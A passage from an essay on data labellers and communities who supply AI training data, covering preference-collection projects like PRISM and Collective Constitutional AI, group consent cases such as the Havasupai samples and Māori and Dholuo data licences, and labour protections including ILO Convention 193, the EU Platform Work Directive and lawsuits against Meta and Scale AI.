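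The result may be hard to repeat elsewhere. DataWorks had hired only 13 people in total, the university subsidised it, and some of the researchers who wrote the study helped to run it. The client wanted to act ethically and had chosen DataWorks for that reason. DiSalvo and colleagues also admit that the data use agreement would be nearly impossible to enforce. If a worker on a large platform stopped a task, they would probably lose the pay and someone else would finish it.

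### PRISM and the choice of whom to ask

The PRISM project tested how much it matters whose preferences a developer collects. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the research platform Prolific. They paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 per person for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

Participants first described their values and wrote a short "constitution" for an AI system. Most then held six conversations with chatbots, on topics including their values and controversies in their country. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant scored each answer on a sliding scale and continued with the favourite. The researchers gave no rules about what counted as a good answer, so the scores reflected participants' own preferences. The project covered 21 models and 8,011 conversations.

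The models' rankings varied with the participants and the topics. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. The researchers also used the data to simulate a small group choosing one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, and groups of only men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US sample, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose well for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

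No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with other models. A representative group can therefore make a fairer choice and still pick a model that most people would not have chosen for themselves. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data to study models that adapt to individual users. Such models could reduce the need for a single choice, but a developer would still have to set some limits for everybody.

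PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues published the participants' input for others to use, but no developer had to act on it. They called participation in this kind of work "thin" because the people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on rules that members of the public had written. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot participants had been confused.

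The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and anything hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. They also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record, so the public could influence how the chatbot answered but not who was allowed to use it.

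Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

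*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true, because a statement that one of the two groups strongly opposed would fail even if most participants supported it. But the method protects only the groups that Polis identifies. If a minority made up 5 per cent of each group and all its members opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.90.

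About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, using AI feedback to judge which answers fitted the principles. The models performed about equally well on maths and language tests, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

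The public's rules governed only the research model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says that Claude still relied on a constitution put together by the company's employees. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as an account of the company's intentions and the "final authority" on its vision for Claude's character.

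In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its own written rules, and adopted some of the changes they suggested. Like Anthropic, it decided which suggestions to accept. The experiments show that a developer can turn public opinion into training rules with at most a modest loss in performance. But for the products people actually used, the developers treated the public's views as evidence and kept the authority to decide.

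### Replacing the public with a workforce

The strongest objection to letting labellers govern a model is that they are a self-selected group. They have the time to do the work, usually need the money, and often have to speak English. PRISM suggests that a choice made by one part of the population can leave others worse off.

Vendors also decide whom to hire and dismiss. If labelling gave people votes, companies would choose their own voters, and workers who depended on the next project might vote as they thought the client wanted. Gao and colleagues warn about "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people for show without giving them power. A developer could do this by presenting the votes of a hand-picked workforce as democratic approval.

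The objection doesn't justify leaving every decision to the developer's staff, who are also unrepresentative. And it isn't a reason against letting labellers have a say over their working conditions, comment on instructions or refuse projects, since none of these lets them decide how a chatbot treats everyone else.

A developer could choose a panel by lottery to decide contested questions about the model's behaviour, and ask experienced labellers to explain to the panel how the model fails. Labellers could serve on the panel if they were drawn, like anyone else. If the panel also did some of the labelling, its authority would still come from the lottery rather than from the labels its members supplied.

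The developer would still have to decide which public to represent. Collective Constitutional AI consulted only American adults, so neither a Kenyan who labelled violent text for a chatbot nor a Kenyan who used one could have taken part. A panel for a model used worldwide should be open to both.

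## How communities can consent and receive benefits as groups

A panel drawn by lottery can represent the public, but some data comes from groups that already have their own name, language or leaders. When a developer records their speech or studies their DNA, the group, as well as each contributor, may have a claim to be asked for consent and to benefit.

### What makes suppliers a community

The HUGO Ethics Committee distinguished two types of community. People are born or raised in a community of origin, such as a family, an ethnic group or a religion. They join a community of circumstance later, by choice or chance, such as a workplace or a labour union. A small town could be either, depending on whether most residents were born there.

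Breton speakers are mostly a community of origin, while the staff of a labelling firm in Nairobi are a community of circumstance. The staff share an employer and its risks but may not share a language or religion, and they leave the group when they change jobs. Some data suppliers hardly form a community at all. The committee observed that people with a common illness such as heart disease may not see themselves as a community, and the same is probably true of strangers who rank answers at home for the same platform.

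A group can consent only if it has a way to make decisions, and it can receive money only if someone can hold the money for it. A union has members and officers for this, but sharing a language doesn't by itself give people an organization that can do either.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe with about 450 members on tribal land in the Grand Canyon and another 200 elsewhere (Burger 2009, *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe*). Diabetes affects about half of the tribe. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with the disease.

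*Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) gives the fullest account of what followed, relying largely on an investigation that the tribe and the university commissioned together. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia, but he told her the tribe would not be interested. He then described a project of diabetes classes, screening and genetic research to the Tribal Council, which approved it.

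More than 100 people signed forms that described a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". From 1991 to 1994, another researcher collected blood with only oral consent and told people the work was about diabetes. The team took samples from over 200 people in total.

Researchers used the samples in 23 papers and dissertations, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, went to a doctoral presentation and asked the speaker whether he had the tribe's permission. The council banished the university's staff from the reservation, and the tribe and some of its members sued.

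Markow argued that the forms covered any disease or behavioural problem. This is a reasonable defence of the schizophrenia research on samples from people who signed, but a poor one for the migration research, and it doesn't apply to people who never saw a form. Even so, a federal court dismissed the informed consent claim, reasoning that the donors knew they were having blood drawn, so even a false statement about the purpose would not have invalidated their consent.

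Other claims were still pending when the university settled. On 20 April 2010 it agreed to pay $700,000 to the 41 members of the tribe who had sued, or about $17,000 each, according to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010). *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) reports that the university also returned the remaining samples and agreed to a five-year joint project on education, health and economic development, which could benefit the whole tribe.

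### Harm to people who gave no blood

Honest consent forms would have prevented much of this, but a donor can accept risks only for herself. The tribe said that the inbreeding and schizophrenia studies stigmatised its members and that the migration studies contradicted their religious beliefs. A paper that describes the Havasupai as inbred would affect the reputation of all 650 members, including more than 400 who gave no blood, even if all 200 donors had knowingly agreed to research on inbreeding and migration.

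*Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, an article on a widely shared collection of DNA samples, points out that research can stigmatise a group even after the donors' names are removed, if the samples still carry the group's name.

Harm to a group doesn't always justify giving it a veto, however. Few people think historians should need a religious leader's permission to contradict religious beliefs about the past. The case for group consent is stronger when the group is so small that a finding reflects on every member, and when its members already face discrimination, both of which were true of the Havasupai.

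### Three standards for group consent

The best-known standard for group consent is free, prior and informed consent, which appears in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before the project starts. The San's consent to the Hoodia agreement was not prior, because they signed it years after the patent. Under the standard, the people decide collectively, through their own institutions.

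The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply this thinking to data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which are guidelines for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't cover who gains from the reuse.

The San Code of Research Ethics followed a dispute over a genetic study published in 2010. Researchers had sequenced DNA from four San elders in Namibia, who consented on video because they could not read or write. Three universities and Namibia's health ministry had approved the work. San organisations objected that nobody had asked them, and that words such as "Bushmen" in the paper were demeaning. The researchers replied that the elders had chosen the terms themselves. San leaders then worked with lawyers,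 geneticists and ethicists on the code, which appeared in 2017.

| Standard | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Free, prior and informed consent | Governments | Seek a people's agreement, through its own institutions, before adopting laws or approving projects that affect it |
| CARE principles | Anyone who collects, holds or uses Indigenous data | Make sure the people benefit, respect their authority over the data, account for how they use it, and put the people's rights and wellbeing first |
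| San Code | Researchers who work with San people | Show respect, fairness, care and honesty, and get the community's approval |

None of these binds an AI developer by itself. The declaration is not a treaty, and the other two are voluntary unless a funder or an ethics board requires them. Research guidelines can also be too vague to follow. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 guidelines, found promises to protect the community from harm without instructions for doing so. Some guidelines also suggested broad consent for "future research", which could leave a community as exposed as the Havasupai were.

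### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built a transcription tool, a synthetic Māori voice and a pronunciation app called Rongo. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes its largest project, Papa Reo, a government-funded platform that should let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools.

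People who use Rongo can share recordings of their voices. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, the broadcaster Te Hiku Media is the kaitiaki, or guardian, of these recordings. It can use them to improve its speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and help revive the language.

Outside developers must sign a binding agreement before using Papa Reo. Kukutai (2024) reports that the agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora, which are collections of speech or text that could train a competing model. Because the broadcaster runs the service, it doesn't need to go to court to turn away an applicant or cut off a developer who breaks the terms. It has far less control over a developer that finds Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, trained its speech recognition model Whisper on audio collected from across the internet, some of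 it in Māori.

The licence also depends heavily on trust. Te Hiku Media calls it a "living license" that will evolve "as we see fit", so someone who shares a recording today can't know its future terms. Speakers may reasonably accept this from an organisation that has worked for the language for more than 30 years. But they are choosing a guardian to make later decisions for them, which is different from giving informed consent to each use.

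### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Te Hiku decides who can use its tools. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, launched in 2024, instead opens African datasets to everyone but sets different conditions for users in rich and poor countries. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025), written by the licence's lead designers, explains why. An ordinary open licence gives a large technology company and a Kenyan start-up the same permission, but the large company already has the computers and staff to turn the data into a product, and may reach customers while the start-up is still applying for grants.

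Under the new licence, everyone must credit the contributors and share any adapted dataset on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, access to computers or an equal part in a joint project.

The rules for local users are less clear. Okorie and Omino say that users in developing countries can sell products based on the data, but only outside those countries. CIPIT's *NOODL*, from a Kenyan research centre that helped to draft the licence, says that these users must keep the data within developing nations. If Okorie and Omino are right, a Kenyan company could not sell a reading app to the community whose speech it had used, even though that community is supposed to benefit.

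According to Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, by April 2026 the licence covered just one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset at Maseno University chose the licence in workshops. The Mozilla Foundation supported the licence and also paid for Tarkowski's review, but the review openly describes the licence's gaps. The licence includes little detail on how benefit sharing should work in practice, and its extra duties don't apply to China, so a two-person company in Estonia would owe a benefit but Alibaba would not. Esethu, a later licence from the African research lab Lelapa AI, avoids this by separating African countries from all others.

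Enforcement is the biggest weakness. Okorie and Omino accept that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace or take action against people who break the terms. They want governments to set and enforce a standard for AI developers. Without one, a company that ignores the licence is as unlikely to face consequences as one that ignores the Cali Fund.

### Who may sign for a language

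The Dholuo contributors could license their own recordings, but they could not consent on behalf of all Dholuo speakers. If 500 people had taken part, they would have been 0.01 per cent of those speakers.

A tribal council that governs 650 people can plausibly speak for them. But the San are scattered across several countries, and Kabata points out that the South African San Council works in only one. She also cites Botes, who found that San people in South Africa made decisions without referring to the council. Māori have several bodies that speak about data. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (October 2025) reported on a framework from Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works for a group of tribal leaders and is separate from Te Hiku.

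A sensible compromise is to let a group control the collections it builds, but not the language itself. The Dholuo contributors could then refuse to share their recordings with a developer, but they couldn't stop other speakers from making new ones. This would weaken their bargaining position, because the developer could go to whoever asked for less. But if they controlled the language, a few hundred people could prevent 5 million speakers from getting a chatbot that works in Dholuo.

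### What dissenters can do

Group consent should add to individual consent, not replace it. If a council approves a project, any member should still be free to refuse to give blood or record her voice. Refusing keeps her data out, but it doesn't protect her from what researchers publish about the group, so she also needs a chance to object before the council decides. The agreement also needs to expire, so that the group can change its mind.

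A harder case is when a member wants to take part but the leaders object, as in the San study. A ban is easier to justify for DNA or sacred stories, which can expose other people, than for everyday speech. Karaitiana Taiuru, who has proposed five licences based on Te Hiku's, wants the rights of individuals balanced against those of the group. But if the leaders do the balancing, dissenters have little protection against them.

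### Leaders, contributors and everyone else

Leaders may also keep the benefits for themselves. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, a university laboratory that publishes a dataset could ask for new computers as its benefit, and the people whose voices were recorded might get nothing. There is no sign that Maseno University has done this. Tarkowski notes that the licence's designers expect communities to help choose the benefit, but the licence does not require it. Published accounts and a vote among contributors would make abuse harder. The designers also promote a "split sheet", a form that records each contributor's role and percentage of the work.

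Even an honest leader must choose between the contributors and the wider group. Suppose a company pays $50,000 to use a Dholuo dataset that 200 people recorded. The leader could give each contributor $250 or buy something that all Dholuo speakers can share, such as schoolbooks.

A speech recording uses a shared language and also takes work, so the fairest solution is to pay for the two separately. If each of the 200 speakers worked 20 hours at $5 an hour, their wages would total $20,000. The company should pay this on top of the $50,000, which could then go to the group without reducing the speakers' wages.

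### Preferences are not heritage

Unlike a language, which exists before a developer arrives, a preference label records what one person thinks when asked. Suppose a developer hires 100 Dholuo speakers to compare two answers about whether a widow should inherit her husband's land, and 60 prefer one answer and 40 the other. Nobody can speak for the group on this question, because its members disagree and some will change their minds. If community leaders had to approve the labels, they could suppress whichever view they disliked, and young people and women might lose most.

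The labels could still harm the group. If the developer trained a model to present the majority's answer as what Dholuo speakers believe, the model would misrepresent the 40 and many people who were never asked. A political campaign could also use the labels to learn how to manipulate the group. Paying the labellers does not mean their community benefits. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, warn that data labellers in poorer countries may be helping to build systems that do little for the places where they live.

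The best protections here are a careful sample, a public description of who took part, and a ban on using the labels to profile the group. A representative panel would be better than leaders' consent for deciding how the model should answer.

Groups can also produce labels together. Gao and colleagues held workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news reports about violence against women. They discussed the reports and worked towards what the researchers call a "tactical consensus". The participants were a community of circumstance, united by their work and a cause. Gao and colleagues wanted to reward the participants' labour without turning the relationship into a simple transaction, but found it hard to do both.

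A group has the strongest claim to a benefit when a label draws on something its members share, such as the Breton language. A developer could then reasonably support Breton schools as well as pay the labeler. Someone who ranks career advice in English draws on nothing that belongs to a particular community of origin. The workforce has the best claim to act for that person, and a union could represent it better than a council of elders.

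## Labour rights as an alternative to benefit sharing

Unions usually ask for better wages and safer work before they ask for a share in the product. Some people think secure pay, safe conditions and the power to bargain would fix what is wrong with labellers' work, and that campaigning for royalties or a fund would be a distraction.

The sums involved give this view some support. Some of the American workers surveyed by the Alphabet Workers Union spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks. Paying them for that time at the median hourly wage of $15 would give them another $6,240 a year. A $20 million fund shared equally among 100,000 labellers would give each of them $200. Paying for waiting time also doesn't require estimating what a label is worth.

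But many labellers have no right to this money, because the law treats them as self-employed or nobody enforces the rules. A new treaty and a new European law are meant to help.

### Whom Convention 193 covers

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention 193, the first treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions.

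The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as a company that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or arrange paid work for a client. It protects the people who do this work, online or in person, whether they are employees or self-employed. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists data labelling among the jobs the convention covers.

The convention clearly covers a freelancer on Outlier. It is less clear whether it covers an employee in Sama's Nairobi office, because an outsourcing firm with human managers may not count as a platform, though it might if it used software to score workers and assign tasks. The convention also applies to intermediaries that supply workers to a platform. It does not cover people who contribute without pay, such as chatbot users.

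The developer that buys the labels appears in the convention only as the "recipient or requestor" of the service. Nearly all the specific duties that governments must impose fall on platforms. Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if including them would cause serious problems.

### Pay, suspensions and data under the convention

Governments that ratify the ILO's Convention No. 193 must make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the work and pay are actually organised. A company can't make someone self-employed just by saying so in a contract, as De Stefano (2026) explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. A labeller who can't negotiate her price or decide how to do the work may legally be an employee.

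Classification affects pay because the convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments only have to consider extending it to self-employed workers. All workers must receive what they are owed on time and in full, but the convention doesn't specify whether they are owed anything for waiting. Subasinghe, the legal director of an international transport workers' union, argues that older ILO conventions already cover waiting time, because they define working hours as time at the employer's disposal. This is a good argument for workers who must stay at their desks between tasks, but a weaker one for those who can log off whenever they like.

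The convention also lets workers ask for a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect their access to work, and for a review if software withholds their pay or closes their account. The Outlier worker who lost three months of work and never learned why could have used the right to an explanation, but only if software had made the decision. Bot Populi, an online magazine, points out that that right may not apply when software and managers decide together.

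The review must have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano thinks this means a person must be able to reverse the decision, while Bot Populi warns that the wording could let someone simply approve whatever the software decided. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and may be reading the text generously. National laws could adopt either interpretation.

Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. De Stefano applies this rule to online workers exposed to harmful content. Imminent danger would be easier to show for a courier in a storm than for a red-teamer, whose nightmares may develop over months.

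The data protection rules cover only personal data. A red-teamer could ask the platform to delete her face scans, but she probably couldn't stop it from selling attack transcripts that no longer identified her. Bot Populi observes that the convention contains little about workers' interest in data as its producers. The convention gives them no claim on the value of a model.

Collective bargaining is workers' strongest route to better terms, and governments must protect it for both employees and the self-employed. Platforms must also tell workers' organisations how they use automated systems, but the convention doesn't expressly require them to negotiate over those systems. It doesn't mention the secrecy agreements that can stop workers from organising, and it directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

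### Ratification and national choices

Convention 193 binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026. In September, unions in Mauritius were still asking their labour minister to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Even if two countries ratified it in December 2026, it would not take effect until December 2027.

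Governments that ratify the convention will have to fill many gaps with little guidance. Human Rights Watch reports that the ILO had planned to publish detailed recommendations alongside it but ran out of time.

The United States voted against the convention, and Bot Populi lists India and the United Kingdom among the governments that abstained. The American vote doesn't prevent other countries from regulating American vendors. If Kenya ratified, it would have to apply the convention to work done in Kenya, including work for a platform based in San Francisco. Kenyan officials might still struggle to make a company pay if it has no office there.

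### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. It protects people who work in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

Its main tool is a presumption of employment, described in *Zero for 27* (2026), a post on the blog Thoughts of a European. If a French labeller shows that a platform directs and controls her work, for example by setting her rates, timing her tasks and monitoring her screen, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. If it can't, she gets the French minimum wage and paid leave. Under Convention 193, a country could leave her to prove her status, even though the platform holds most of the evidence.

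The directive also gives workers information about automated systems and a right to contest important decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. A person, not software, must decide whether to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations, which could restrict the kind of screen capture that Scale AI uses on some projects.

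Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) had counted three, namely Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which a Hungarian news report lists alongside them (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*).

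The European Commission can take the other 23 governments to court, where they may face fines. Meanwhile, a labeller in France can't normally sue a platform under the directive itself, because a directive binds private companies only through national law. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections, Stawiska reports.

| | Convention 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
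| Who is covered | Paid platform workers in countries that ratify | Platform workers in the EU |
| Employment status | Based mainly on the facts of the work | Presumed employment if the platform directs and controls the work |
| Minimum wage | Guaranteed only to employees | Available to workers who count as employees under national law |
| Account suspension | Explanation and review of automated decisions | A person must decide, and workers can contest the decision |
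| Share of the product's value | None | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | Apparently no ratifications | National laws on time in four of 27 states |

### The Kenyan cases against Meta and its contractors

Both laws are mainly about platforms that treat employees as freelancers. The Facebook moderators in Nairobi, by contrast, were employees of Sama, and they want Meta to be responsible as well because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it.

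Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. A second group sued in 2023 after Sama dismissed its moderators. *Kenya*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline of the second case, says the moderators accuse the companies of dismissing them for organising. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

Press reports differ on how much money the second group wants. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million, while ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion. Both companies have defended their employment practices.

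The moderators have won several preliminary rulings. In 2023 the employment court provisionally treated Meta as their true employer, partly because they worked on Facebook's own software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) reports that this cleared the way for a trial. The employment court later refused to pause the case while Meta tried to appeal to the Supreme Court.

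In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta executive and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination. By then it was hearing the two cases together, and the larger one had 187 petitioners, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether either company broke the law. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, which is 120 million shillings (a little over $900,000) each.

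Even a favourable court order may not get workers paid quickly. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* says Sama and Meta disobeyed orders to keep paying the moderators' salaries while the case continued.

Kenya's parliament may have made later cases against clients much harder. In August 2026 it approved amendments that make outsourcing firms answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) say in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the amendments in effect free Meta and other clients from legal responsibility. They also report that President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in 2024 that nobody could take them to court again.

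Making only the outsourcing firm liable could leave workers with a claim against a company that can't pay. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing work from Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The client has more money, and its decisions about price and volume affect conditions at the vendor. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants tighter regulation of outsourcing for this reason.

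### American lawsuits

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators, many of whom worked for its contractors. It didn't admit wrongdoing, so the settlement didn't establish that clients are legally responsible for contractors' staff.

Workers' lawsuits over AI training data have mostly targeted vendors. In December 2024 and January 2025, workers filed three lawsuits against Scale AI in California. In two, they alleged that the company had underpaid them by misclassifying them as contractors. In the third, they alleged that writing and reading about violence and abuse without proper safeguards had harmed them psychologically. Scale said it would defend itself. A misclassification suit against Surge AI, another large vendor, followed in May 2025.

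California's usual test for employment favours the workers. To treat someone as a contractor, a company must prove that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business of the same kind. A labelling vendor would struggle to argue that labelling is outside its usual business.

If the workers won, they could recover unpaid wages and damages, but not part of a model's profits. American companies often require workers to take disputes to private arbitration, and many other cases end in settlements. Lawsuits like these may therefore compensate some people without a court deciding what a developer owes to those who label its data.

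### Voluntary sourcing codes

Developers can set standards for their vendors without waiting for a court ruling. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its subcontractors must follow strict rules on safety, fair compensation, non-discrimination and workers' rights, and that it acts on breaches. AFP (2025) reports that another company requires a minimum rate of $16 an hour for data labellers.

A specific pay figure is more useful than a promise of fairness because workers can compare it with their own pay. But the figure may leave out unpaid time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $16 an hour and waits another eight hours without pay earns $12.54 for each hour at the computer.

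There is very little public evidence that vendors follow these codes. Many of the Kenyan workers Wilson and colleagues surveyed said they had worked directly for OpenAI, but the survey doesn't show what OpenAI's projects paid. Without a published minimum, an outsider couldn't tell whether even $200 a month broke OpenAI's rule on fair compensation.

Developers may also undermine their own codes when they negotiate prices. Fairwork describes outsourcing firms that have to produce a lot of work quickly or risk losing the contract. Suppose a developer requires a wage of $16 an hour but pays the vendor $18 an hour. If the vendor's other costs are $5 an hour, it must lose money or break the code. A credible code would include a price high enough to cover the wage and the vendor's other costs, and would let workers complain to someone outside the vendor.

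The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, is drafting a code for employers with government ministries and others. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* says the code includes fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. According to the association, the vendor CloudFactory is already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. Willingness to offer these things isn't evidence that workers have received them.

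### What workers' organisations ask for

The Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. Koebler reports that it campaigns for better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), its founding president, Joan Kinyua, also calls for more transparency and describes workers who publicly name companies that treat them badly.

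Other groups have similar priorities. Before the ILO conference, Kenyan platform workers asked for, among other things, fair and transparent pay, protection from unfair suspensions, social security and mental health support. The list in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya platform workers demand fair treatment* does not include a share of profits. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be free to organise and bargain without fear of breaking a secrecy agreement.

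Data Workers United, a new international network, held its first event online in late November 2026, with more than 100 people. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces") that the network plans to support organising for the next two years and hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. Milagros Miceli of the research institute DAIR, one of the groups behind the network, says data workers work the hardest and benefit the least from the AI boom. But the network's stated goals are pay, protection and respect, not royalties or shares.

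The published demands of these groups therefore fit the labour rights position quite well, though their members might still accept a share of the profits. Workers who aren't paid for time spent waiting will probably ask for that pay first, but the complaint that workers gain little from the boom could easily become a demand for profit sharing. These organisations also represent only a small part of the workforce, and specialists on high hourly rates may have different demands.

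### Whether vendors would move the work

Some workers could lose their jobs if their rights improved. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Jessica Pidoux, who helped to map Africa's data supply chains, as saying that subcontractors can profit from hiring where governments enforce rights less strictly.

Suppose a vendor employs 500 people in Nairobi, and a new law adds $50 a month to the cost of each, or $300,000 a year in total. If moving to a country without the law cost $150,000, and everything else stayed the same, the vendor would recover that cost in six months. A government that fears such a move may weaken its own rules, much as communities accept worse terms to attract research in the auction that London and Zollman describe.

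The risk differs between jobs. A vendor can move the ranking of everyday English answers fairly easily, but it would struggle to find Dholuo speakers outside East Africa, or American lawyers outside the United States. Moving also means training new staff, who may make more mistakes. Where employers have a lot of power over wages, as on Mechanical Turk, they may be able to stay, pay more and still make a profit.

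If many countries ratified Convention 193, vendors would gain less by moving, but they could still look for a country with a lower minimum wage. A law in the countries where developers sell their models could do more. If the EU required every developer selling there to prove its labellers received a living wage and pay for waiting time, a vendor couldn't escape the rule by moving from Kenya to another country.

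One advantage of benefit sharing over labour rights is that it need not give developers a reason to move labelling work elsewhere. A developer that paid 0.1 per cent of its revenue into a fund, for example, would owe the same amount wherever its labellers lived.

### Bargaining for a share

Labour rights could also help workers win a share. Many American car workers receive part of their employer's profits because their union bargained for it. Ford's contract has provided about $1,000 per eligible worker for every $1 billion of North American profit. The union didn't have to prove how much each worker had added to the value of a car.

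Labellers would find this harder because most work for a vendor, which doesn't own the model or receive the profits from it. A union would therefore need the developer to join the negotiations. The client can also replace the vendor, as Meta did when it moved its Nairobi moderation from Sama to Majorel. In the United States, independent contractors who jointly set their prices may break competition law, so some labellers may need to establish that they are employees before they can safely bargain.

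If a union did get a developer to negotiate, its members might still prefer a guaranteed raise to an uncertain share, and they might want protection against automation more than either. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36 per cent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A union could ask for notice before a model takes over members' tasks, severance pay, and training for work that still needs people.

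Collective bargaining mainly helps people who are still doing the work. A Kenyan worker who labelled violent text in 2022 may have left the industry, and a chatbot user who corrects an answer without pay has no employer to bargain with. Breton speakers who never rate an answer would also be left out of the negotiations, even if a developer profits from their language.
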